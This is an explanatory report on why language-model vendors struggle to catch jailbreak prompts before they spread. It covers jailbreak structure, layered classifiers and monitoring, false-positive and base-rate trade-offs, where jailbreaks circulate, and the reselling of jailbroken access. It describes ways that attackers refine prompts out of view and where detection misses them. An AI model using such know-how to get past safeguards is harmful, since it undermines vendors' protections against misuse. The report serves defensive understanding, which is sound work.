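# Why language-model vendors struggle to detect jailbreak prompts before they spread, and the trade-offs of proactive detection

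## What jailbreak prompts are and how vendors screen for them

A large language model is an AI system that produces text and code in response to written instructions. Vendors of these models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, offer them to the public through apps and to other businesses through programming interfaces. Vendors forbid certain uses, including help with building weapons and breaking into computers. They enforce these rules partly by training the model to decline and partly by running filters around it. A jailbreak prompt is text written to get a model past these safeguards so that it produces output the vendor means to prevent.

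Thousands of people can copy a jailbreak prompt that one person wrote, so vendors want to catch each prompt while few people have it. This is hard because writers often refine their prompts where the vendor can't see them, attacks make up a tiny share of traffic, slight rewording produces a new text, and many attacks resemble ordinary requests. A vendor can screen more aggressively, but it then blocks more harmless requests, spends more on computing and looks more closely at what its customers write.

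### The wrapping and the payload

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of jailbreak detection on data from 2023, divides a malicious prompt into an exploit and a payload. The payload is the harmful question or instruction. The exploit, or wrapping, is the text around it that gets the model to answer.

Suppose a vendor forbids its model to reveal the murderer in any detective novel. The payload is then a question such as "Who did it?" with the title of a book. The wrapping might be a page of invented scene-setting that ends in a blank and for some reason leads the model to ignore the rule. A user who wants the ending of a different novel changes only what goes in the blank. Real jailbreak prompts often have this form. Piet and colleagues took 76 wrappings, each with a marked place for the user's question, from JailbreakChat, a public website where users posted and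 voted on jailbreaks.

A plain harmful request is a payload without wrapping. Models sometimes answer one anyway because safety training is imperfect, so a harmful answer does not prove that anybody used a jailbreak. Plain harmful requests are easy to confuse with jailbreaks. When Piet and colleagues re-sorted a public collection of supposed jailbreaks by hand, they needed a separate category for harmful questions with no wrapping.

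Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking and usually has a different victim. The attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page or a document, that the model reads while working for someone else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, calls this indirect prompt injection. OpenAI also counts a direct form, in which users try to override instructions from the vendor or an app's developer. The direct form overlaps with jailbreaking, but a jailbreak specifically aims to produce forbidden output.

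Users also try to make models disclose their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Disclosure may embarrass the developer, but it does not help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks excludes such disclosures, and the company publishes its own system prompts.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

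Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies jailbreaks by what they unblock. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests that are probably harmless but that the vendor blocks as a precaution.

Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of target questions in one domain. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as many points on a grading list as the answer of a model without safeguards. OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak more loosely, as one that succeeds across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each.

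A jailbreak prompt is worth sharing when other people can use it. Piet and colleagues argue that a single-purpose jailbreak takes effort to write and cannot be reused for anything else. However, on FlowGPT, one of the sites behind the collection they re-sorted, they found 1,036 single-purpose prompts, mostly long role-play stories meant to draw out sexually explicit text. People do share a narrow prompt when many of them want the same output. When each user has a different harmful request, a prompt is useful to others only if its wrapping can be reused. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its draft severity scale. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability gets zero points for breadth, and one that is already public gets full points for how easily an attacker can obtain it.

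Universal jailbreaks exist for leading models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports one that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. The cost of finding one differs greatly between vendors. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports testing four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but found one for under $300 for each of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

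The label itself can be disputed. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the US government responded with export controls on the model. Anthropic classed the technique as minor because it gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. While the controls were still in force, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) described the technique's severity as contested.

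### One message on its way through the layers

Take the detective-novel prompt again, wrapping and payload together, and suppose a user sends it to a well-defended model.

Vendors first screen a user's message with an input classifier, before the model answers. A classifier is a separate and usually smaller AI system that scores text as harmful or harmless, although some classifiers compute their score from the main model's internal state instead. If the score is high, the vendor can refuse the request or take a milder step. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions that steer the model's answer away from harm. The vendor can also pass the request to a less capable model, as Fable 5 does with the biology questions it blocks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

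If the prompt gets through, it reaches the main model, which the vendor has trained to decline forbidden requests, including some wrapped in jailbreak prompts. This trained refusal can draw on the whole conversation, and it acts through the answer itself. Its strength varies considerably between models. When OpenAI switched off the surrounding classifiers and tested its models on a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The gap partly reflects the test's design, since attacking models had written the prompts specifically to beat earlier OpenAI models. Trained refusal is also slow to update. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a large model costs so much that its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks, whereas a vendor can retrain a small classifier much more often.

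An output classifier scores the answer while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off partway. But an answer may look innocent without the question. For example, "The second one" gives away the ending of a murder mystery only to somebody who knows what the user asked. Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier to address this. It scores the prompt alone at first, then scores each new stretch of the answer together with the prompt. In their tests, paid attackers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt as with separate input and output classifiers. The size of the improvement is uncertain because attackers succeeded only 2 times in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier and 13 times in 695,000 against the separate classifiers. The exchange classifier also cost about 50 percent more to run.

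Vendors screen messages in stages because a strong classifier is expensive to run on every one. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a light classifier scored all traffic and sent about a tenth of it to a heavier one, which made the decision. OpenAI similarly uses a fast classifier to pick out messages that concern biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model to judge whether the answer falls in a forbidden category. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that track the main model's internal activity. When these flag an answer, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a further check clears or blocks it.

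Offline monitoring begins after the user has received the answer, so it cannot block that answer. Unlike a filter on a single exchange, it can cover many conversations and accounts at once. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together to find accounts whose activity looks harmful only in aggregate. Its staff also watch messaging platforms, hacker forums and other places outside the service where attackers may gather.

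The last layer is action against the account, which affects the user's later messages more than the current one. OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, restrict some capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. This is harder with API access, because one customer's account may carry messages from thousands of people. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier for each end user so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

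### Errors and thresholds

Each of these layers misses some jailbreak prompts and flags some harmless requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, warned users that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

A false positive is a harmless request that the system flags or blocks. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless requests that are false positives, and the detection rate is the share of attacks that the system flags. Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which a classifier flags or blocks a request.

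Suppose the vendor in the detective-novel example tests its classifier on 1,000 harmless questions about books and 50 jailbreak prompts, and the classifier gives each a score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags 2 harmless questions and 40 jailbreak prompts, a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent and a detection rate of 80 percent. If the vendor lowers the threshold to 0.6, the classifier flags 10 harmless questions and 47 jailbreak prompts, and the rates rise to 1 percent and 94 percent. The classifier itself has not changed, but the lower threshold catches seven more jailbreak prompts and leaves eight more harmless users without an answer.

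A detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of data caught fewer jailbreaks when they allowed fewer false positives. It caught 98.0 percent of later jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and 95.8 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent.

Vendors tend to decide first how much blocking they can tolerate, then accept the detection rate that results. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to flag 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. This is close to a false-positive rate, but WildChat contains some attacks. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 requests from it. In a trial, the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05 percent of Anthropic's live traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Whether that is low enough depends on how rare real attacks are.

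### What "before it spreads" means

Someone writes a jailbreak prompt, someone uses it on the vendor's service for the first time, and it reaches a wide public. The vendor recognises it at some point, and detection is proactive if this happens before the prompt is widely shared.

A jailbreak prompt may be used on a vendor's model within a minute of being written, if its author experiments directly on that model, or weeks later, if the author works on another model. A vendor that relies on its own traffic cannot recognise the prompt until that first use. To find it earlier, the vendor needs other methods, such as red-teaming, in which it attacks its own system or invites others to do so.

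No exact date marks when a prompt becomes widely shared. Piet and colleagues needed one for their data, so they treated the day a prompt's net votes on JailbreakChat peaked as the day it went "viral". This works for a public site that counts votes, but private channels, which outsiders can read only by invitation or approval, offer no such measure.

Recognizing a jailbreak means identifying its technique, and a vendor can block a prompt without doing so. If a classifier stops the detective-novel prompt because the payload mentions a murderer, the vendor has prevented one answer but does not yet know that the page of scene-setting is a new technique. That technique may work later with a payload the classifier scores lower.

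Piet and colleagues built separate systems for blocking jailbreaks and recognizing them. The blocking detector classifies a prompt before the model answers. The recognition system, which they call active monitoring, starts from an answer that looks harmful. It uses a language model to remove the payload from the prompt, inserts ten other payloads in turn, each for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a test model. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the wrapping is evidently what elicits them, and the system labels it a jailbreak. A single-purpose prompt tends to fail this test because the model keeps returning to the original subject even when the payload changes.

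At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, active monitoring missed 4.1 percent of successful jailbreaks, while the best version of the blocking detector missed only 0.2 percent. But active monitoring caught some unfamiliar attacks that the detector let through. It is too expensive to run on every message, and it works only after the model has given a harmful answer, so at least one user has normally already got what they wanted.

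The Fable 5 case shows how recognizing a jailbreak feeds back into blocking it. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and suspended access for everyone on June 12, when the export controls arrived. It learned of the jailbreak technique from outside researchers, through a report by Amazon. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic does not mention the technique spreading widely in the meantime, so this was proactive detection by the definition above. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

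## How jailbreak prompts spread, and why vendors see them late

Anthropic learned of the gap in Fable 5's safeguards because researchers at Amazon reported it. People who want to keep using a jailbreak have no reason to report it, and vendors often learn of their prompts late. The usual explanation rests on three premises, each partly true: people refine their prompts where the vendor cannot read them, early use leaves few traces in the vendor's traffic, and the prompts that leak publicly do so late or hardly work. If all three premises always held, a vendor could almost never recognise a prompt before it spread.

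### Where people refine prompts

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of how jailbreak prompts circulate. It collected 15,140 prompts that people posted during ChatGPT's first year, from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (sets of chat rooms that people enter through an invite link), three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own labels. Three people then labelled a sample of 400 by hand and agreed with one another almost every time.

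Those 1,405 prompts came from 803 accounts, and 632 of the accounts, about 79 percent, shared only one, so most contributors were not refining prompts in public. But 28 accounts stayed active for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine jailbreak prompts each. The most active, a Discord user, refined and posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. In 2023, a vendor trying to find new prompts early would probably have learned more from these 28 accounts than from all the others.

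Many people who try jailbreaks have no strong reason to keep them secret. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey, found that many users try them to explore a chatbot's limits, to entertain themselves, or to get information the chatbot has refused to give. Those who do it for fun may well want to show others the result.

Shen and colleagues tracked prompts through their many edits by comparing each pair of texts character by character and grouping the close matches. They found 131 groups. About 91 percent contained fewer than nine prompts, and a typical small group involved two accounts and two sources and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger groups involved 24 accounts and seven sources on average, and lasted 208 days.

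Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites such as JailbreakChat 23 days later on average. This delay is weak evidence that people refined the prompts in private, because anyone can read Reddit. It mostly means that a vendor watching only the websites would have been about three weeks behind one that also read Reddit and Discord.

A group of prompts that the researchers named "Anarchy" is better evidence. It began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay may have been deliberate, since the people sharing the prompts asked one another not to post them on public platforms, where they might be detected. The Anarchy prompts in the data span 159 days, so a vendor that monitored only Reddit would have missed the first 142 days of their development.

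However, even the Anarchy prompts were not well hidden. Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and inspecting the 20 largest results. A vendor's employee could have done the same and joined. The study could not reach groups that stay out of directories, so its data omit any prompt that never left such a group, and real delays may be longer than the measured ones. Sharing also shifted toward public sites. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75 percent of the jailbreak prompts in the data, and two of the largest groups of prompts appeared only on FlowGPT, a public site.

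A channel's privacy depends on how people join it. *TeleHunt* (Ricaldi, Asanache and Allodi, 2026) divides cybercrime communities on the messaging service Telegram into three types: public ones, which anyone can find by searching; private ones, which require an invite link; and vetted ones, which require an administrator's approval. The researchers started with 86 known communities and followed the links, usernames and forwarded messages in them to other communities, then repeated this for up to three rounds. In two weeks they found 6,022 communities, of which they classified 3,471 as cybercriminal.

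Public communities made up between 73 and 97 percent of the results, depending on where the search started and which pointers it followed. When the search included invite links, about a fifth of the communities were private. Vetted communities made up less than 3.6 percent of the results in every case.

These figures cover cybercrime in general, and jailbreak sharing may look different. They also probably understate the share of closed groups, because a vetted group is counted only if somebody has posted a pointer to it where the crawler can read it. The crawler rarely found the same community twice, which suggests that it missed many others.

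Even after joining a group, an outsider may read a message about a new jailbreak without realising what it is. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026), a study of cybercrime chats on Discord, describes overlapping conversations that depend on insider knowledge and the community's own expressions.

Newer reports suggest that some sharing still happens out of view, though they count or describe posts and do not trace how prompts spread. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens reports jailbreak activity between July 2025 and July 2026 on forums and in code repositories, Telegram channels and direct messages. In June 2026 the security company ZeroFox quoted a user of a criminal forum who said that sellers offer cheap jailbreak prompts through Telegram channels and bots. That is one anonymous person's claim,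 and it does not show how many prompts are sold or whether they work.

### Rehearsing on models no vendor observes

An author can also refine a jailbreak prompt in private. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the models on their own hardware, where the developer sees neither the prompts nor the answers. An author can try hundreds of versions on such a model and move to a vendor's service only when one looks promising.

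Criminal forums offer some help with running models this way. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found only 32 that concerned uncensored models, which are open models with little or no tendency to refuse. Most of these promoted finished applications, but in the rest, skilled users shared instructions for building applications that run locally. A person who already has an uncensored model may not need a jailbreak.

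Whether rehearsing a prompt on another model helps against a vendor's model depends on how well the prompt transfers between them. In 2023, Shen and colleagues tried prompts written for ChatGPT on four other models, three of them open, and the most effective prompt for each model got it to answer 91 to 97 percent of forbidden questions.

A later study, *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025), found much less transfer when it tested prompts from online communities on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It rewrote each prompt in 71 ways, and only about 17 percent of these techniques succeeded more than 2 percent of the time in more than one model family. The two results are hard to compare because the earlier one describes the best prompts, while *PrompTrend* describes techniques applied to a whole collection. But a jailbreak author who tests a prompt on other models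 can no longer count on it working on the vendor's, and normally cannot download the vendor's classifiers to practise against, so the final testing has to happen on the vendor's own service.

### How visible early use is

Suppose people use a new jailbreak prompt 20 times in one day, each in a separate conversation, and the vendor's staff read a random 1 percent of all conversations. The staff have a 99 percent chance of missing any particular use and about an 82 percent chance (0.99^20) of missing all 20, which leaves an 18 percent chance of seeing the prompt at least once. At 500 uses, the chance of seeing it is over 99 percent.

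Reviewers can read a jailbreak prompt without recognising it. If they recognise only half of the ones they read, the effective sample falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

| Uses of the prompt | Chance of finding it if reviewers always recognise it | Chance of finding it if they recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% |

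A prompt used 20 times a day reaches 300 uses in 15 days, and by then reviewers who recognise it on sight will probably have found it. Whether that is early enough depends on how fast the prompt spreads in those 15 days.

A 1 percent sample is also an optimistic assumption. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, it would mean reading 100,000 of them. If staff could read only 1,000, their chance of seeing a prompt used 500 times would be about 5 percent.

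This arithmetic limits human review, but classifiers can still screen every message. A successful jailbreak has by definition got past the classifiers that block in real time, so the vendor needs to check messages again by another method. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes defences against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, assigns this second check to offline monitoring. A classifier that runs after the model has answered can be larger and slower, since no user is waiting for it.

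With such a classifier, reviewers also don't have to sample at random. If it flags one in ten uses of the new prompt, and a reviewer reads and recognises each one flagged, the chance of finding a prompt with 20 uses rises from 18 to 88 percent. This works only if staff have time to read everything the classifier flags, including false alarms. The vendor also needs a record of prompts to analyse, which it may lack for customers whose contracts forbid it to keep them.

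Refining a jailbreak on a well-defended service can leave traces, because the attacker fails repeatedly before succeeding and the vendor's classifiers score every failure. The paid attackers who tested Anthropic's exchange classifier, for example, almost never succeeded. Reusing a jailbreak can take work too. In an earlier public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, Anthropic found that participants who had already answered seven still needed at least three hours of active effort for the last.

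These attacks were much easier to notice early on than the premise of nearly invisible early use assumes. But the evidence comes from a company's tests of its own defences in a narrow field. FAR.AI found that some other leading models took far less effort to break, and an attacker who needs less effort leaves less evidence. A vendor can also learn from a run of blocked requests that somebody is attacking, but not which version of the prompt will eventually work.

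Some sellers let many people use a jailbreak without sharing its text. They put it behind their own website or tool, where customers type only their requests. According to the security company Rapid7, most underground AI services in early 2026 relied on jailbreaks, interfaces to commercial models, modified open models or some mixture of these, rather than on original models built by criminals.

In *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, Mascellino (2026) describes one such product, a commercial hacking tool that a Russian-speaking developer built on jailbroken Claude models. Sellers can operate entirely in public. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd reports on a chatbot for criminals that resells jailbroken access to Grok. Google indexes its website, which has a public pricing page.

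With reselling, a popular jailbreak may never appear on a forum, because customers don't need to see the prompt. But reselling also makes the prompt easier for the model's vendor to notice. All the customers' requests reach that vendor, possibly through a few accounts and with similar text around each request. A monitoring system that compares conversations therefore has much more evidence than it would with 20 separate users.

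### What reaches public view

*PrompTrend* describes a system of the same name that Gasmi and colleagues built to find new jailbreaks in online communities. Every hour from January to May 2025, it checked three Reddit forums, public Discord servers about AI, the code-hosting site GitHub, the social network X and several security forums. It searched posts for 127 terms connected with attacks on language models, and a language model then judged whether each matching post was relevant. This produced 352 candidates, of which 312 were readable. The researchers then removed near-duplicates, which left 198 distinct prompts.

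Of these, 85 (43 percent) came from Discord, 31 percent from Reddit, 18 percent from GitHub and 8 percent from the security forums. Gasmi and colleagues describe Discord as the place where communities devise and improve jailbreaks that later move to slower platforms. The figures only partly support this, because they show where the software found prompts among the places it watched. Watching more Discord servers would probably have raised Discord's share. The study also took a single snapshot and did not follow prompts from one platform to another. The servers were public, so a vendor could have read them too.

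Only 2.0 percent of attempts across all 71 rewritings and nine models produced harmful content. The rate ranged from 0.6 percent for GPT-4.5 to 4.1 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. Prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent for prompts from GitHub.

The 98 percent failure rate counts every combination of prompt, rewriting and model, so it doesn't mean that 98 percent of the prompts were useless. A prompt that fails in 70 versions and succeeds in one is still a working jailbreak, and some of the rewritings may have spoiled prompts that worked in their original form.

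The paper also reports much higher success rates, about 11 percent for prompts it scores as low-risk and 17 percent for those it scores as moderate-risk. These rates are based on 22,152 tests, exactly one ninth of the study's 199,368 attempts. The two sets of rates would be consistent if a test counted as a success whenever the prompt worked on any of the nine models, but that is a guess from the arithmetic. By either count, most attempts with publicly available prompts failed.

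None of the 198 prompts scored in the top third of the paper's risk scale. Gasmi and colleagues take this as a sign that the most dangerous prompts stay within private research or criminal groups. They may be right, but a collection of public, English-language posts would give the same result if very few such prompts existed.

Working jailbreak prompts have also become harder to find on criminal forums, according to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). The researchers selected 97,895 AI-related discussions, dated November 2022 to December 2025, from an archive of forum posts at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others. Forum users' early successes with jailbreaking gave way to frustration after late 2024, and the methods they did find usually lasted only a few days or a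 week.

Many users turned to jailbreaking open models that they ran on their own computers. A downloaded model does not change, so a jailbreak for it keeps working. However, the forum users found these models slower and generally much less capable. When Hughes and colleagues extended the study to July 10, 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, and the methods had become more elaborate.

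If a jailbreak lasts only days, most prompts would stop working before they reached a public website after a 23-day delay like the one in 2023. Prompts could stay around much longer in the earlier period. One of the five most effective prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had been online for more than 240 days, though the comparison is rough because a prompt can stay online after it stops working. Hughes and colleagues also relied on what forum users wrote instead of testing the prompts, and people with a good jailbreak may prefer to keep quiet.

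Old prompts continue to circulate long after they have become less effective. Stevens found a criminal-forum post advertising a free ChatGPT jailbreak that had been around since 2023, and describes many early copy-and-paste prompts as unverified and often ineffective. Some commercial products were no better. Hughes and colleagues quote the apparent developers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot, who admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak. Vendors still cannot ignore old prompts, because changing a few words can make weakened ones work more often, as Shen and colleagues found.

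The number of posts about jailbreaks doesn't reliably show how many working prompts exist. The security company Group-IB counted 251 requests or listings for jailbreaks on dark-web forums in the first nine months of 2025 (about 28 a month), almost twice as many as in all of 2024. Requests could rise because working prompts are harder to find. Security companies also sell protection against the threats they count, and Hughes and colleagues warn that this gives them an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

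### Paying others to watch, and the limits of joining

Vendors hire specialists to search beyond the obvious public sites. Anthropic says it pays threat-intelligence companies, which collect information about attackers, to look for black markets for jailbreaks and for universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It says they also look for leaked API keys, the credentials that let software use the model. Keys from customers whom Anthropic has exempted from its classifiers are especially valuable, because a thief with one can skip much of the jailbreaking.

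ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026) illustrates how such companies work. They combine public sources and social media with direct access to criminals and their groups through covert channels. ZeroFox adds that it cannot always verify the information independently. The vendor may therefore receive only a rumour that someone is selling a prompt, without the prompt itself. The vendor cannot train a classifier on a rumour, but may have reason to look more closely at recent traffic.

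Closed groups are also hard to enter and to keep up with. In the searches by Ricaldi and colleagues that followed invite links, between 34 and 49 percent of all pointers failed, and the odds of failure rose by roughly half with each week of a pointer's age, so an investigator has to act on a fresh link quickly. In a vetted group, an administrator may also ask who the newcomer is. Once admitted, the investigator may find little of value. Hughes and colleagues noticed a marked increase in obvious scams on criminal forums during 2026, most of them fake offers of access to Claude.

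A group may expect newcomers to prove themselves by contributing, and an investigator who contributes a working jailbreak helps to spread it. Buying a prompt gives the seller money and a reason to find more. Using a false identity may break the platform's rules. Whether any of this is legal depends on the country and exactly what the investigator does.

Academic researchers stay well within that limit. Gasmi and colleagues used only public data and followed the platforms' terms of service. Hughes and colleagues and Ricaldi and colleagues both had ethics committee approval. Both also cite British Society of Criminology guidance that allows research on publicly accessible communities without each member's consent. That justification is much weaker for groups that approve each member individually. Hughes and colleagues altered the posts they quoted and did not name the forums, because users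 could face legal trouble if they were linked to a forum. They also list possible psychological harm to researchers and a low probability of retaliation.

A vendor under pressure to stop an attack may accept more of these risks than a university would. But the vendor would be watching hobbyists as well as criminals, and most of what it collected would be unrelated to new jailbreaks.

### Why private prompts come to light anyway

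Anthropic argues that a dangerous jailbreak is unlikely to stay private for long. To do harm with a vendor's model, an attacker has to use the prompt on it, and each use gives the vendor another chance to notice. In the weapons cases that worry Anthropic most, it expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. For the jailbreak to stay private that long, everyone else looking for jailbreaks would have to miss the same weakness, including people who publish what they find and people who hope for a reward from the vendor.

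Someone who sells the prompt also runs the risk that any buyer might reveal it or report it to Anthropic for a reward, so the seller would have to choose buyers carefully. The buyer risks being detected during the purchase. Anthropic thinks a weapons builder is unlikely to obtain a jailbreak this way and use it for long.

In May 2025, Anthropic expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be available to anyone with an internet search on no more than one day in every five to ten. The forecast covered only Anthropic's own models and one field of misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little help. Someone who wants a single piece of malicious code, for example, may get it before slower monitoring detects the jailbreak.

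Anthropic was also somewhat reassured by its finding that jailbroken models often gave worse answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks and found the opposite. Most of these came from experienced attackers working against real safeguards, while earlier research had relied mainly on academic attacks. Late detection matters more if a jailbreak leaves the model's abilities largely intact.

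Sharing a prompt widely tends to expose it. The Anarchy prompts reached Reddit even though members had asked one another to keep them off public platforms. But nobody can calculate from such cases how often secret prompts leak, because the ones that stayed secret are missing from the record.

A prompt is likely to leak sooner from a larger group. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance per week of passing the prompt to an outsider who makes it public. The chance of a leak within a week is then 87 percent in a group of 200 but only 5 percent in a group of five, where the prompt could easily stay private for months.

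If those five people use the prompt a total of 20 times a day, they will have used it 140 times after a week, and a vendor that reviews a random 1 percent of conversations will have a 76 percent chance of having seen it. The vendor's own traffic is therefore a much better place than the forums to look for a small, careful group's prompt, provided that reviewers can sample that heavily and recognise an unfamiliar attack among millions of ordinary conversations.

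## Rare attacks and false alarms at large scale

Classifiers can score millions of conversations, more than any team of reviewers could read, but they make more mistakes as traffic grows. Because nearly all of that traffic is harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Reviewers may then miss a new jailbreak prompt among the false alarms, even though the classifier flagged it.

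### Base rate and precision

The base rate is the share of all traffic that consists of attacks. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are attacks. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of all conversations that are attacks and that the classifier flags. The denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless but still flagged.

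As an illustration, suppose a vendor handles 100 million conversations a day, 1 in 10,000 of them is an attack, and its classifier detects 95 percent of attacks. The classifier flags 9,500 of the day's 10,000 attacks and misses 500. If it also flags 1 percent of the 99,990,000 harmless conversations, it raises 999,900 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are attacks, is then 9,500 / (9,500 + 999,900), or about 0.9 percent.

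| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | False alarms per attack caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999,900 | 105 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 99,990 | 11 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 1 | 49% |

Catching more attacks hardly changes these figures. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a classifier that caught every attack would still have a precision of only 1.0 percent. To make a flag informative, the vendor has to reduce false positives.

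The base rate matters just as much. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, precision rises to 49 percent if 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and falls to 0.9 percent if only 1 in 100,000 is. Vendors can't know their base rate exactly, because they would have to count the attacks they missed. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on detecting deepfake fraud, recommends reporting precision for a plausible range of base rates instead of a single value.

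Published figures give only a rough idea of that range for language models. OpenAI estimates in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that about 0.056 percent of conversation turns, or 1 in 1,800, would contain an answer that potentially violates its harassment policy if no other safeguard intervened. Many of those answers may not involve a jailbreak. The 54 jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues found in WildChat amount to about 1 request in 365. At that rate, the classifier with 0.1 percent false positives would have a precision of 72 percent. Jailbreaks aimed at weapons are presumably much rarer than jailbreaks overall.

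### What a false alarm costs

If the vendor blocks every flagged conversation, each false alarm interrupts a user. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, somebody who starts 20 harmless conversations a day would have one blocked every 50 days on average. At 1 percent, it would be one every five days. The rate varies widely between users, since a microbiologist writes many more suspicious-looking messages than someone planning a holiday. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it expected many false positives among biology users and chose to accept them.

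If the vendor's only response to a flag is to have staff review the conversation, the user notices nothing, but the reviews take staff time. A reviewer who needs three minutes per conversation gets through 160 in an eight-hour day. The vendor in the example would need about 6,300 reviewers at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, 680 at 0.1 percent and 120 at 0.01 percent.

A smaller team can read only a sample of the flagged conversations. Suppose people use a new jailbreak prompt 20 times in a day, the classifier flags 19 of those uses, and the team reads 1,000 flagged conversations at random. If the classifier's false-positive rate is 1 percent, the team has a 2 percent chance of seeing the prompt at least once. That chance rises to 16 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, and to 63 percent at 0.01 percent. These estimates are optimistic, because a classifier is less likely to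 flag unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak.

The vendor can also have another AI system review the flagged conversations. This uses computing power, but the vendor can then tolerate a much higher false-positive rate than it could with human reviewers. So it makes sense to set separate error budgets, with a high threshold for blocking and a lower one for review.

Whether a review team can handle a detector's false alarms depends more on their number than on the false-positive rate. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector for malicious software packages in two settings. On PyPI, a large public registry, the researchers set the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent, and the detector found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised 2.2 false alarms. Inside one company, they set the rate to 10 percent, but the detector raised only 1.2 false alarms a day because the company used few packages.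 No attack occurred there during the 37-day trial, so every alert was false. The researchers still considered the setting reasonable because an engineer needed only a few minutes a day to check the alerts.

How many false alarms are acceptable also depends on what a flag triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of a bank, where more false alarms may be acceptable if a flag leads to calling the customer back before a large payment than if it blocks routine calls. Similarly, for a language model, an automatic check that delays an answer by a second is much easier to justify than a ban.

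### How a good overall score can hide a useless detector

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is almost meaningless when attacks are rare. In the worked example, the classifier with a 1 percent false-positive rate is about 99 percent accurate, but a program that never flags anything would be 99.99 percent accurate.

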